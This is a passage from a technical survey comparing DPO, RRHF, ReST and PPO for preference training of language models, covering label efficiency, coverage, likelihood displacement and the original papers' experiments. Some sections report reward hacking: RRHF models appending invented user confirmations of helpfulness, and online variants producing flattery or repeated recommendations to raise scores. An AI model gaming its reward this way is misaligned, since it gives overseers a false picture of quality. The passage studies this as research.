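|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both routes reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | The two-stage route is at least as good | Either can win |

Experiments on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) tested the two one-sided cases by freezing some of the model's layers. The two-stage method beat an online version of DPO when only the policy was restricted and lost to it when only the reward model was restricted.

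Shi and colleagues proved that when labels are limited, a reward model can need fewer pairs than DPO, even if both can represent the right answer and have equally many features. Their example is a task with two-token responses. A reward model scores the finished response, so it can learn each token's contribution separately. A policy has to choose the first token before the second exists, so the right probability for the first token depends on how good the likely continuations are. That depends on the reference model as well as the reward. If only a small number $k$ of the $d$ features affect the first token's reward, most of the reward model's weights for that token are zero, and an estimator can use this to learn from fewer pairs. In their construction, the policy's weights are not mostly zero because they also depend on the reference model.

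The squared error in reward gaps is then of order $k\ln d/n$ for the reward model and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough for an effective reward model. If $k = 50$ of $d = 1{,}000$ features matter, $k\ln d$ is about 345, so the reward model needs about a third as many pairs as DPO.

This result applies only under narrow conditions. The lower bound for DPO holds only once $n$ is of order $d^2$, which is a million pairs in the example, and most preference datasets are much smaller. The $k\ln d/n$ rate also requires an estimator that caps the number of nonzero weights. The version that is efficient to compute has a guarantee of $\sqrt{k\ln d/n}$. At a million pairs that is about 0.019, compared with 0.001 for DPO, so the guarantee no longer shows an advantage for the reward model. Ordinary reward-model training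 uses neither estimator.

Their experiment is more relevant to small budgets. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, both as a reward model and with DPO, using three random seeds. The reward model recovered preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. This compares two reward functions and doesn't show which method produces better text.

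Any saving in labels at the reward-model stage also applies to ReST, and to RRHF when a reward model ranks its responses. RRHF trained directly on human labels should not have this saving.

### Coverage, and losses that fail where data are thin

All of these bounds depend on which responses the annotators saw. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analysed this dependence for offline methods that differ in their loss, the policy that normalises the log-probabilities, and any extra constraint. DPO uses the logistic loss and normalises with the reference model. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) also normalises with the reference model, but its squared loss trains each log-probability gap towards a fixed target. SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) compares responses without a reference model. It uses a hinge loss, which is zero once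 the preferred response leads by a set margin, plus an imitation term that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

Their main theorem bounds the KL divergence between the target policy $\pi^*$ and the trained policy $\pi$, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how far the policy's expected loss is above the minimum, and it typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The coverage constant is $C$, the curvature of the loss is $c$, and the range of the log-probability gaps is $R$.

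Coverage measures how well the dataset represents the responses a good policy would give. $C$ is large enough if it is at least the largest ratio of a response's probability under $\pi^*$ to its probability in the data. Suppose the target policy gives a short, direct answer 20% of the time, but only 0.1% of the responses in the dataset are short and direct. The ratio is 200, and 10,000 pairs contain only about 20 such answers. Because $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, if $C$ doubles, keeping $\epsilon$ the same takes four times as many pairs.

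*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives lower bounds showing that any offline method needs some coverage, although a cautious algorithm can manage if the data cover one good policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO and IPO require global coverage, meaning that the data must cover every response a policy might give. For online reinforcement learning, covering policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model is enough. This is because online training samples from the current policy, so the KL penalty acts on whatever the policy has started to produce, whereas DPO's implicit constraint acts only on responses in the dataset.

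Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises when a gap is wrong, and the logistic loss is nearly flat at large gaps. If DPO's implicit reward is 7 higher for the preferred response, the implied odds are 1,100 to 1 and the loss is 0.0009. If it is 9 higher, the odds are 8,100 to 1, but the loss is only 0.0008 lower, at 0.0001. Sparse data therefore provide little information about how large the gap should be, and the loss on a pair with a single label always falls as the gap grows.

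Agarwal and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, using a prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra model as the judge. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after 2,000 steps and then collapsed, whether or not the loss included a reference model. With the squared loss, it peaked at about the same time and stayed high. At the end of training, the average log-probability gap was 73 for DPO but less than 5 for IPO. At DPO's gap, the curvature of its loss was 0.00066, compared with 0.25 at a gap of zero. Removing the reference model from the squared loss made the summaries slightly but consistently worse.

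The squared loss matches the data exactly only if the probability of a preference rises linearly with the reward gap, which is a less realistic assumption than the Bradley-Terry formula. The experiment covers only one model and one task.

This analysis does not quite cover RRHF, because the theory leaves out its division by length. The closest method is SLiC, which also has no reference model in its ranking loss and adds an imitation term. However, when a reward model supplies a consistent order, RRHF's ranking loss has no curvature once the policy matches that order, so a bound of this kind gives no guarantee. Any limit on RRHF's behaviour when data is scarce must then come from the imitation term.

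New samples can repair poor coverage. Shi, Zhou and Du, in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that DPO converges linearly with uniform sampling and quadratically with a sampler that follows the policy. The error might fall from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 under linear convergence, and from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001 under quadratic. Their result assumes exact gradients, so it applies to the number of optimisation steps rather than the number of labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) does address labels, in a setting where each round of DPO on fresh samples improves the coverage of the next. The first and last batches account for most of the total data need, the first because coverage starts out poor and the last because precision takes many pairs. Plain DPO has only the first batch, and ReST draws new samples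 but collects no new human labels for them.

### The ceiling on imitating the best samples

If a model could imitate the selected responses perfectly, filtered imitation would reach exactly their average reward. The simplest filter is best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Let $F(r)$ be the probability that one response scores at most $r$. The best of $n$ scores at most $r$ only if all $n$ responses do, and this has probability $F(r)^n$. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of the best is

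$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\int r\;n\,\phi(r)\,\Phi(r)^{n-1}\,dr$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The table gives this average together with two limits from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, and the chance of beating a response from the starting model is at most $n/(n+1)$. The unit of KL divergence is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

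| $n$ | Average score of the best, in standard deviations above the mean | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 256 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

Going from 4 responses per prompt to 16 raises the ceiling by 0.74 standard deviations, but going from 64 to 256 raises it by only 0.49 and takes 192 more responses. More labels make the scores more accurate, so the highest-scoring response is more often a good one, but they don't change the ceiling.

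Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, best-of-$n$ can at most make the better answer certain. The true divergence therefore never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with $n$. The formula is nearly exact when every response is very improbable, as with long texts.

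ReST keeps every response that scores above a threshold. If scores are normally distributed and the threshold keeps the top sixteenth, those responses average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, at a KL divergence of $\ln 16$, or 2.77 nats. Both the reward and the KL divergence are a little higher than for best-of-16.

DPO's target has no comparable ceiling. Multiplying a normal distribution of rewards by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts its mean without changing its spread, and a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations corresponds to a KL divergence of $\delta^2/2$ nats. At 0.64 nats, the KL-optimal policy gains 1.13 standard deviations of reward, against 1.03 for best-of-4. At 1.84 nats, it gains 1.92, against 1.77 for best-of-16. Filtering therefore gains only slightly less reward than the optimal policy at the same KL divergence. DPO's formula allows the policy to move further by lowering $\beta$,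 provided the data cover the region it moves into.

Repeated rounds can take filtering past the ceiling of a single round. Suppose the policy learns to imitate best-of-4 perfectly, so that its scores now follow $F^4$. Drawing four responses from this policy and keeping the best gives

$$\big(F(r)^4\big)^4=F(r)^{16}$$

Two rounds of best-of-4 match one round of best-of-16, but they use 8 responses per prompt instead of 16. Four rounds match best-of-256 and use only 16. Repeated rounds save responses because each new round starts from a policy that has already stopped producing most of the poor ones. In this calculation, a large enough single round could reach everything that the repeated rounds reach. A real network may go further, since what it learns from one prompt can improve its responses to others, or it may fall short because it imitates imperfectly and the errors build up.

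### Why the preferred response can become less likely

Contrastive losses have no such ceiling, but they are prone to likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem to how a language model represents similar responses.

Before predicting a token, the network compresses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and its dot product with the hidden vector gives the token's raw score, or logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. On a pair of one-token responses, DPO pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other token's vector. If the two token vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token.

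In this example, a model should prefer "No" to "Never", and each word has an invented two-number vector. The difference between the two vectors is $(0,-1)$, and the hidden vector moves by that amount.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Never | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−1, −0.5) | +0.5 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

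The DPO loss falls because "No" went from 45 times as likely as "Never" to about 122 times as likely. But "No" itself became less likely, and the probability moved to "Yes". If the pair had been "No" over "Yes", a step of the same size, measured as one full difference vector, would have raised the probability of "No" to 0.96.

Razin and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses and averaged the results over ten prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as lower-case "yes".

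The effect can also be serious in ordinary training. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was preference-trained to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the pairs consisted of two refusals, so lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by the similarity of its hidden vectors and removed the most similar pairs. This prevented the fall, while adding an imitation term helped less.

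This problem can be worse with a small dataset. A developer with few pairs tends to make more passes over each one, and every pass further widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. There are also fewer other pairs to constrain the probabilities of the remaining responses. ReST with its usual loss avoids this mechanism, and RRHF's imitation term works against it.

*Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, links displacement to DPO's need for data. Its training set has 30,000 pairs of Python solutions to 1,200 LeetCode problems. Several models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek, wrote the solutions, and LeetCode judged whether they were correct. The test set has 474 later problems. The supervised model scored 21.2% before preference training.

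| Share of the training pairs | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.4% | 22.6% |
| 40% | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| 60% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| 80% | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| 100% | 19.8% | 25.8% |

PPO improved with every increase in data, but DPO peaked at 40% and ended below the supervised model. The blog post attributes this to DPO's reliance on old samples and its lack of a value model that could assign credit to individual tokens.

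The table has no error bars or repeated runs. With 474 test problems, a success rate near 21% has a standard error of up to 1.9 percentage points, so DPO's rise and fall could be chance. The final difference of 6 points between the methods is less likely to be chance. But other models wrote DPO's training responses, while PPO also learned from its own, so the source of the data may explain as much of the difference as the loss does. The pair count is also odd. The post mentions five responses per problem, which would give at most 12,000 pairs for 1,200 problems. Five responses from each of several models would allow 30,000, but these pairs would overlap heavily, like the 15 that RRHF forms from six responses.

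A second experiment trained on a single pair of answers about the volume of a box, identical except that one gave 600 and the other 500. The probability of both answers fell. The model initially gave the correct volume, gave 100 at the third step, and was correct again at step 3,100. The DPO formula helps explain why such a pair is difficult. The answers have the same text and probabilities up to the first differing digit, so these terms cancel and the loss doesn't directly push the model to keep the shared reasoning likely. One pair shows that this can happen, but not how often. Shared text isn't necessary for displacement, since Razin and colleagues observed it with one-token responses.

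In Nika and colleagues' bounds, the amount of data needed grows with the number of features, because what a model learns from one response carries over to others. The blog post claims that the number of samples needed for accurate reward estimates grows exponentially with response length, which would be true if a model had to learn about every possible response separately.

### What the theory leaves out

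The theory's largest omission is pre-training. If every parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model counts as a feature, $\sqrt{d/n}$ with 10,000 pairs gives a gap of about 840, on a scale where the gap cannot exceed 1. Fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs nevertheless works, presumably because a pre-trained model already has the useful features and only a few directions still need to change. Nobody knows how many such directions there are for a given reward model or policy. The comparison between the two routes depends on whether $d_R$ is smaller than $d_P$ in practice, which therefore can't be determined from the theory.

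The bounds also assume a well-chosen $\beta$ and mostly describe the policy at the minimum of its loss, but developers often keep a default $\beta$ and stop training early. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, stopping DPO at 2,000 steps would have produced a good model and avoided the later collapse. Tuning requires held-out labels, which come out of the same budget.

For ReST and RRHF, the accuracy of the reward model on new text matters most. Shi and colleagues measured a reward model's error on the pairs it was trained on, but ReST uses the model to score new responses from a changing policy. If scores and true quality are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.7, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raises true quality by an average of 1.24 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 if the scores were perfect. After several rounds of filtering, even that correlation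 is doubtful, because the training pairs contain few responses as good as those being scored. A typical best-of-256 response is in the top 0.4% of what the starting model writes. If that model also wrote the 20,000 responses in a set of 10,000 pairs, only about 80 of them would be that good.

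## What the three original papers tested

The papers that introduced RRHF, ReST and DPO do not test their methods against each other. The ReST paper mentions DPO as concurrent work, while the RRHF and DPO papers cite neither of the other two methods. Each team compared its method mainly with PPO and supervised fine-tuning, on tasks of its own choosing.

| | RRHF | ReST | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Dialogue, film reviews | Translation | Film reviews, summaries, dialogue |
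| Policies | Language models of up to 7 billion parameters | Small translation models | Language models of up to 6 billion parameters |
| Training signal | Scores from a reward model | Scores from a reward model | Preference pairs |
| Main judge | The same reward model | The same reward model | GPT-4, or a sentiment classifier for reviews |

### RRHF against PPO on dialogue

Yuan and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset. Each conversation ends with two possible replies from an AI assistant and a label showing which one a person preferred. A pass over the data took about 1,200 steps of 64 prompts, which implies about 77,000 prompts. The starting model had to write four new replies to each prompt, or about 300,000 in total.

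The RRHF experiments started from three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model: LLaMA, Meta's base model; Alpaca, which is LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions; and Alpaca fine-tuned further on the preferred HH replies. The table gives the average reward on test prompts, where higher is better.

| Starting model | Before training | After PPO | After RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
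| Alpaca fine-tuned on HH | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |

PPO and RRHF started from the same models and used the same reward model, trained on HH labels, so their label budgets match. However, RRHF also trained on the dataset's two replies to each prompt, while PPO trained only on its own samples. The PPO settings came from a software library's example for a different model with 6 billion parameters, and the RRHF paper reports no tuning of them for LLaMA or Alpaca.

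RRHF's samples in the table came from diverse beam search, which forces the candidates to differ. With top-p sampling, the random method that the PPO runs used, RRHF starting from Alpaca scored −0.96. Drawing four replies from untrained Alpaca and keeping the best scored −0.97.

Human judges saw no clear difference between RRHF and PPO. In 100 pairs of replies from the Alpaca-based models, they preferred RRHF's reply 27 times and PPO's 25 times, and called the other 48 ties. With only 52 decisive verdicts, RRHF's true share of such verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 66%, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage for either method. On 30 pairs that all the judges labelled, two judges gave the same verdict only 57.7% of the time on average.

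RRHF did much better against the dataset's preferred replies, with 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses. But those replies were a weak baseline, with an average score of −1.24, below the −1.18 Alpaca scored before any preference training.

### How much RRHF gained from extra samples

The RRHF experiment most useful for the question of equal budgets varies the source of the training responses. Every run in the next table starts from Alpaca and uses the same reward model, so the label budget is constant and only the responses differ.

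| Responses to each prompt | Average reward of the best training response | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the dataset | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Four from Alpaca | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Two from the dataset, four from Alpaca | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Second round, with new samples from the trained model | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Third round | −0.65 | −0.94 |

Training on only the dataset's two replies, which plain DPO would also use, left Alpaca 0.13 worse than before. This is probably because RRHF's imitation term teaches the policy to copy the better of the two replies, and Alpaca could already write better ones. LLaMA and the fine-tuned Alpaca also finished at −1.31 with this data, which was a large improvement for LLaMA, from −1.89.

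Adding four of Alpaca's own samples to the dataset replies raised the result by 0.29. Adding the dataset replies to Alpaca's samples raised it by only 0.06, little more than the 0.04 range between repeated runs. The human labels still mattered, because the reward model that ranked the samples was trained on them. At a fixed label budget, though, RRHF's result depended heavily on how many responses it could generate and score.

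The size of this effect may be exaggerated because the reward model that ranked the training responses also scored the final model, and Yuan and colleagues did not ask people to rate the model trained only on the dataset. Extra samples also help less when the starting model writes badly. With LLaMA, training on all six responses gave −1.34 using diverse beam search and −1.27 using ordinary beam search, compared with −1.31 from the dataset alone.

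When RRHF trained without the dataset replies, learning only from Alpaca's own samples as PPO does, it fell slightly behind PPO instead of drawing with it, scoring −1.08 against −1.03. A small test on film reviews gave a similar result. GPT-2 was trained to continue the opening of a review, and a classifier scored how positive the continuation was. Supervised fine-tuning scored 0.539 and PPO 0.796. RRHF scored 0.861 when its training data included the reviews' real continuations but only 0.799 without them, so nearly all of its lead over PPO came from those additional responses.

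In most runs, the final reward is close to the average reward of the best training response, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF learns to imitate best-of-n sampling. The gap between the two rewards grows with repeated training, from 0.07 after the first round to 0.19 after the second and 0.29 after the third. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The models had learned to add an invented exchange in which the user confirms that the reply was harmless and helpful, which raised the reward. The team cut off these additions when scoring the final models but not the training samples. The second round still brought some real improvement, since human judges preferred its replies to the first round's in 10 of 100 pairs and called the other 90 ties.

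### Removing the ranking loss

Without its ranking loss, RRHF only imitates the best of the six responses, similar to a single round of filtered imitation. Yuan and colleagues tested this version on Alpaca, using samples from ordinary beam search. The reward was −1.03 with the ranking loss and −1.14 without it, just above the −1.18 of Alpaca before RRHF training. Imitation alone therefore did not bring the policy close to the quality of the best-of-n training responses, which averaged −1.00.

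This is the closest any of the three papers comes to testing RRHF against ReST, since both versions use the same prompts, responses, scores and starting model. It is still a rough substitute, because ReST could have kept several good responses to one prompt, dropped prompts whose best response was poor, and raised its threshold over several steps. The paper also reports only one result for each version.

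The ranking loss also made the policy better at choosing between HH replies when its average log-probability per token was used as the score. Alpaca trained with RRHF picked the human-preferred reply in 61.75% of test pairs, compared with 45.13% for Alpaca without further training and 46.03% for Alpaca trained with PPO, both worse than guessing. PPO therefore raised the reward as much as RRHF did but barely improved the policy's ability to rank other models' replies.

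### When RRHF sampled during training

Yuan and colleagues also tried an online version, which sampled from a copy of the policy that they refreshed every 32 steps. Its reward rose to 0.34, far above every other result, but the replies consisted of thanks, compliments and offers of further help. The text also scored as less natural. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts it, was 64, compared with about 15 for the standard version.

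Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the reward to −0.86 and the perplexity to 20. The reward was still higher than PPO's −1.03, and the team considered the replies satisfactory.

Perplexity did not reveal the same problem on film reviews. Without a KL penalty, online RRHF reached a reward of 0.990 by adding an identical recommendation of the film to many reviews. Its perplexity was 32.08, the same as for RRHF without online sampling. A common sentence has low perplexity however often a model repeats it across prompts, so low perplexity is weak evidence that a policy has stayed close to its starting point.

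In a final experiment, ChatGPT replaced the reward model and scored five responses to each of about 46,000 instructions. The responses came from ChatGPT itself, an older OpenAI model, LLaMA and Alpaca. On 80 test questions, the RRHF model scored 612 points in total, against 574 for Alpaca fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses alone. Both models were trained on the same instructions, but RRHF had more responses to each one, plus the scores. The experiment used no human preference labels, so it provides little evidence of how efficiently RRHF uses them.

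### ReST on machine translation

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST only on translation, which already had well-established reward models. Their reward model, Metric X, scores a translation from the source sentence without a human translation for comparison. The main experiments for which the paper breaks down sample counts used IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English dataset. The policy generated 100 translations of each source sentence, or 16 million in one Grow step, at a sampling temperature of 0.8. Two other experiments covered Chinese to English, with 890 million samples, and English to Chinese, with 3 million.

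| Training on IWSLT 2014 | Average reward, out of 100 | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 70.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps in the second | 83.1 | 32 million |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 | 24 million |

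The baseline's 16 million is puzzling because, according to the text, that model trained only on the original human translations. Training on all the new samples without a filter added only 1.0 point. Filtering the same samples with rising thresholds added another 5.9 points, and a second Grow step added 5.3 more. On the English-to-Chinese data, a second Grow step added only 0.8.

Reusing one set of samples kept the sampling budget equal but not the amount of training. Each Improve step ran for 500,000 updates, after which the team kept the checkpoint with the highest reward, so four steps added two million updates. Some of the 5.9-point gain may come from this longer training, although a model has little to learn from spending more time imitating its own unfiltered output.

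PPO raised reward by just 0.7 over the supervised baseline. Its BLEU score, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human one, dropped by nearly 8 points, while ReST's stayed the same. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that PPO may have been exploiting the reward model. But a policy that succeeds at this normally shows a large rise in reward, so a poorly tuned run seems at least as likely. They took the PPO set-up from earlier translation research and do not report trying several configurations.

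### ReST's losses and human ratings

The team also tried several offline reinforcement learning losses in the Improve steps, including GOLD, which learns from existing examples and weights them by estimated reward, and B-VMPO, which uses a learned value function and a KL penalty. On Chinese-to-English translation, with one Grow step and one Improve step at a threshold of 0.8, plain imitation produced the highest reward. It also beat GOLD at every number of Improve steps the team tried. Methods based on Q-learning, which estimate the value of each possible next token, did not notably improve on the supervised baseline. Those estimates are hard to learn with 32,000 possible tokens at every step.

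Human raters ranked the variants differently from the reward model and favoured a single Grow step. They also gave B-VMPO high scores. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute this to its value function and KL penalty, which they say prevented it from overfitting to the reward model. The reward model's scores predicted quality less accurately as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Part of the problem was that the reward model was trained mostly on good translations from strong systems. Its scores varied widely for translations that people rated 3 or below on a scale from 0 to 6. The proposed remedy is to have people label samples from the latest policy and retrain the reward model between Grow steps. In an equal-budget comparison, these labels would have to count toward ReST's budget. The experiments never vary the number of human judgements used to train the reward model, so they do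 not show how much worse ReST would perform with fewer.

Picking the best of several translations after training also helped. The best ReST version needed fewer than 10 samples per sentence to match the reward of the supervised baseline with 200. With three Improve steps and 200 samples, ReST reached the maximum possible reward and scored higher than the human translations in the dataset. Since the human ratings had already diverged from the reward, a perfect score is not good evidence that ReST translated better than humans.

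### DPO on film reviews

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task where the true reward was known. The task was to continue the first few tokens of a film review with positive text, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the result was. GPT-2 Large generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The classifier's ranking of each set of four gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total.

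The DPO paper compares 22 models trained with different methods and settings. It measures each model's reward and its KL divergence from the reference model every 100 training steps, and plots one against the other so that a method doesn't look better just because it moved further from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat both PPO with a reward model trained on the same preference pairs and PPO that directly used scores from the classifier that assigned the rewards.

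This is weaker evidence about sample efficiency than it first appears, because PPO lost even when it had direct access to the reward. That version did not have to estimate rewards from pairs, so a shortage of labels cannot explain the loss. DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, and the gap suggests that the PPO runs did not get close to it, even though the team had normalised PPO's rewards and tuned its settings further than the standard library did. The experiment shows that DPO was easier to optimise on this task, at a label budget that was probably generous for such a simple distinction.

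### DPO on summaries

The summarisation task used Reddit posts and human preferences between summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues had already collected. Rafailov and colleagues do not state how many preference pairs they used. DPO, PPO and fine-tuning on the preferred summaries all started from the same version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that had already learned to summarise from human examples.

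GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. As the temperature increased, PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's and could drop to the level of the original GPT-J. Fine-tuning on preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the starting model, so DPO's gain depended on comparing preferred summaries with rejected ones.

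The Reddit summarization test is the DPO paper's fairest comparison with PPO, although PPO also trained on Reddit posts that had no preference labels. DPO outperformed PPO without using those posts. It also did better on news articles, on which neither model had received preference training. DPO's summaries of the articles beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

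In 272 judgements, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The judgements covered about 150 pairs, most of which two people rated, so the margin of error is roughly 6 to 8 percentage points. People preferred PPO's summaries to the supervised model's by about the same margin, choosing them 57% of the time.

GPT-4's judgments depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, GPT-4 preferred DPO's in 47% of the pairs, so PPO would have won. When the prompt also asked for concision, DPO's share rose to 54%. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because it agreed better with human preferences overall. That choice was reasonable, but the 7-point difference between two reasonable prompts is larger than a 4-point difference between two methods.

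### DPO on dialogue

For dialogue, the DPO team used 170,000 HH conversations and the base model Pythia-2.8B. They fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred replies before applying DPO. GPT-4 then judged the model's replies against the dataset's preferred replies on test prompts with a single exchange.

Of the methods that needed little sampling, only DPO improved on those replies. It performed about as well as, or better than, drawing 128 replies from the fine-tuned model and using the reward model to pick one. Its quality peaked early and then slipped slightly, which Rafailov and colleagues suggest might be over-optimisation.

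The dialogue experiment does not include a fair test against PPO. The team tried a publicly available PPO model trained on HH data but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model, so they used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO. This assumes that PPO would have done about as well as best-of-128 because both optimize for high scores from the same kind of reward model.

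One example in the DPO paper shows that both the dataset's labels and the GPT-4 judge could be unreliable. The prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 2, and the dataset's preferred reply was 11. The DPO model answered correctly but added a long, invented explanation. GPT-4 chose 11 and described it as accurate.

### Why PPO and best-of-n cannot link the papers

All three papers compare their method with PPO, but on different tasks. RRHF matched PPO on dialogue, DPO beat it by a modest margin on summaries, and ReST beat it by 6.2 to 11.5 points on translation. An indirect ranking based on these results would put ReST first, DPO second and RRHF third.

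The ranking assumes that PPO was equally strong in each comparison, but the evidence is against this. In translation, PPO barely improved on supervised training. In the RRHF dialogue experiments, it ran with settings from another model. In summarization, it clearly but moderately outperformed supervised training. A large win over a weak PPO run may therefore be weaker evidence for a method than a draw with a strong one.

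The RRHF and DPO results are not directly comparable, even though both papers used the HH dataset. Both methods improved on the dataset's preferred replies, but RRHF started from Alpaca, which already scored higher than those replies under the reward model, while DPO started from a smaller base model. The two papers also used different judges to measure the improvement.

Best-of-n is a better baseline in one respect, because it has almost nothing to tune. It also sets the upper limit for a model trained for one round to imitate filtered samples. On summarization, DPO's highest win rate was above that of best-of-n with a reward model trained on the same preferences. This is some evidence that DPO would beat one round of best-of-n imitation at an equal label budget, although ReST can exceed that limit with further rounds.

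DPO matched best-of-128 and RRHF matched only best-of-4, but this doesn't show that DPO beats RRHF, because the experiments scored responses differently. In the RRHF experiment, the same reward model picked the best response and scored it, so best-of-4 got full credit for responses the model overrated. In the DPO experiments, GPT-4 did the scoring, so any such errors counted against best-of-n. These errors would matter more at 128 samples than at 4, because a larger set offers more chances to pick a response that the reward model overrates.

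## RRHF against DPO on the same preference pairs

RRHF and DPO can both train directly on labelled pairs, so comparing their losses requires no reward model or new samples. Two studies of language models and one of a simulated robot include both methods as baselines for some other method, so none of the teams had a reason to favour RRHF or DPO over the other.

### Four settings with separate tuning

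Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) made the most careful of these comparisons in *SimPO*. They tested their new loss, also called SimPO, against RRHF, DPO and six other offline methods, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B as the policies.

The team trained each model in two settings. In the Base setting, they fine-tuned the pre-trained model on conversations, then ran preference training on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses rated by GPT-4. In the Instruct setting, they started from the developer's chat version and had it generate five new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM, a small ranking model, scored these responses, and the team paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Within each setting, RRHF and DPO therefore had the same pairs, labels and sampling budget. The labels came from other models, so the experiment doesn't measure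 how well either method uses human judgements.

Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate differed between methods and strongly affected the results, so they tuned it separately for each, trying four values from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. They also tried weights $\lambda$ of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10 on RRHF's imitation term, which has a weight of 1 in the original method, and $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO. If they ran every combination, they tested 16 configurations for RRHF and 12 for DPO. They trained every method for one epoch with a batch size of 128, which had generally worked best in preliminary experiments.

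The main benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against its own answer to the same question. Because such judges tend to prefer longer answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. A regression estimates how much the difference in length influenced the verdicts, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 technical questions with those of an older GPT-4 model and does not control for length. In MT-Bench, the judge rates answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

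| Setting | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | Before preference training | 8.4% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 4.8 |
| | RRHF | 11.6% | 10.2% | 5.8% | 5.4 |
| | DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 5.9 |
| Mistral Instruct | Before preference training | 17.1% | 14.7% | 12.6% | 6.2 |
| | RRHF | 25.3% | 24.8% | 18.1% | 6.5 |
| | DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 16.3% | 6.3 |
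| Llama 3 Base | Before preference training | 6.2% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 5.2 |
| | RRHF | 12.1% | 10.1% | 6.3% | 5.8 |
| | DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% | 6.5 |
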